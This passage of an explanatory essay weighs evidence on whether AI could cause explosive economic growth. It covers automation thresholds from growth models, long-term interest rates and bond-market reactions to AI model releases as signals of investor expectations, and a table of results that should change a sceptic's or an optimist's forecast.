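Tests also tend to measure work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own for years while GDP hardly changed. They think this is more likely in the near term than both kinds accelerating.

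Progress can stall even within a narrow field. Suppose training an AI model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing power at all, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other stage. Observers who saw only the rapid improvement in the first stage could mistake a brief spurt for the start of an explosion. Some better algorithms also help only when laboratories use more computing power, so a shortage of chips would limit progress from them however good AI became at research.

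The share of tasks AI does is closer to what the growth models require. Davidson and colleagues calculate that explosive growth could follow if AI took over 13% of tasks in every sector, including research. Taking over 8% would double the long-run growth rate. These figures assume that people's remaining tasks never become bottlenecks. Even then, the explosion could take decades if automation were just above 13%. A sceptic who expects strong bottlenecks has little reason to accept the threshold, so automation passing 13% would not settle the argument by itself.

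The kind of task also matters. In the same model, automating a task in computer hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in producing final goods. A survey that counted all tasks equally would hide this difference. A survey would also need to separate tasks AI does alone from those where it helps a person. Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy consists mostly of the second kind, because he assumes that AI saves about a quarter of the labour in each task.

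### Interest rates as evidence

Investors also make forecasts, and they lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates reveal what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more to attract their money. In the simplest version,

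real interest rate = ρ + g/s

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and s measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and s at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expected AI to kill everyone would also stop saving, which would raise the rate too. A high rate would therefore show that investors expected either very fast growth or extinction, but not which one.

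Chow and colleagues support the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, high real rates tended to come before periods of faster growth, although many of those periods overlap. In their original 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

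Low interest rates are stronger evidence against a near-certain explosion than against a possible one. Suppose investors expect growth of 1% for 20 years, followed by a 10% chance of a decade at 30%. In the same model, the real rate on a 30-year bond rises only from 2.0% to 2.3%. If the explosion happened, the bond's final payment would be worth little to people who had become so rich, but the 90% chance of ordinary growth keeps the bond's price up. If the chance of the explosion were 50%, the rate would be about 4.1%. An investor could hold Davidson's 2021 view that explosive growth this century is more than 10% likely and still buy bonds at ordinary rates.

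The theory itself is also in doubt. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that the form of growth matters. Extra money stays valuable and saving remains worthwhile if AI keeps inventing goods that people badly want, or if people care only about being richer than their neighbours. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people who fear losing their income save more.

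*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bond rates moved around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

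This is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts if good AI news raises expected growth. Taken at face value, the average release lowered investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 points, or made an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, seem slightly less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors expect faster growth. AI profits might go mostly to wealthy households that save a lot, or the bonds might seem safer because growth would improve the government's finances. Their data cannot show which of these explanations is right.

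The effects are also hard to add up. Thirty cuts of 0.05 points would lower expected growth by about 1.5 points in three years, which is most of the economy's usual growth per person. The combined effect of all AI news may be smaller, because *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that interest rates rose after the release of open models, which anyone can download and run. By contrast, Andrews and Farboodi cite a model in which US technology firms' large investment in AI implies high but very uncertain expected growth.

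Bond markets seem to react to AI news, which is some evidence that investors take it seriously. But economists can explain a fall in rates by either slower or faster expected growth, so forecasters should give the direction of the movement little weight.

### Results that should change a forecaster's mind

A result is useful if the forecaster's own view makes it unlikely. The thresholds in this table are judgements. The productivity threshold, 3.3% a year, is the average growth rate from 1948 to 1973, so sustained growth above it would be hard to dismiss as another computing boom.

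| Evidence | Should move a sceptic | Should move an optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Growth well above 3.3% a year for five years, in services as well as technology | Growth still below 2% ten years after most firms adopt AI |
| Labour's share of income | A steady fall towards a third | No further fall as AI takes over more tasks |
| AI research | Randomised trials in which each index point adds well over 15% to research effort | Trials in which the gain per point shrinks |
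| Other research | Output that grows with computing power instead of staff | Much faster AI research but no faster progress elsewhere |
| Investment | AI revenue that pays for continued rapid expansion | Slower growth in computing power, followed by slower AI progress |

A sceptic who doubts that AI can automate its own research should change that view if the trials succeed, but could still expect bottlenecks to limit growth in the wider economy. An optimist can likewise keep the same forecast after a decade of weak productivity growth by pointing out that electricity took longer to raise productivity.

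A single year of 12% growth in a frontier economy that was not recovering from a recession would refute most sceptics. No single year could refute an optimist, who can always say that the growth explosion has not started yet. The optimist's forecast becomes testable only if it specifies a level of AI capability and a deadline for faster growth to follow. For example, an optimist might give a 70% chance that growth passes 5% within ten years of AI being able to do any remote job more cheaply than a person, while a sceptic gives 10%. A reader who began by thinking the two views equally likely should lower the probability of the optimist's view to 25% if the deadline passes without such growth, and raise it to 88% if growth passes 5% in time.
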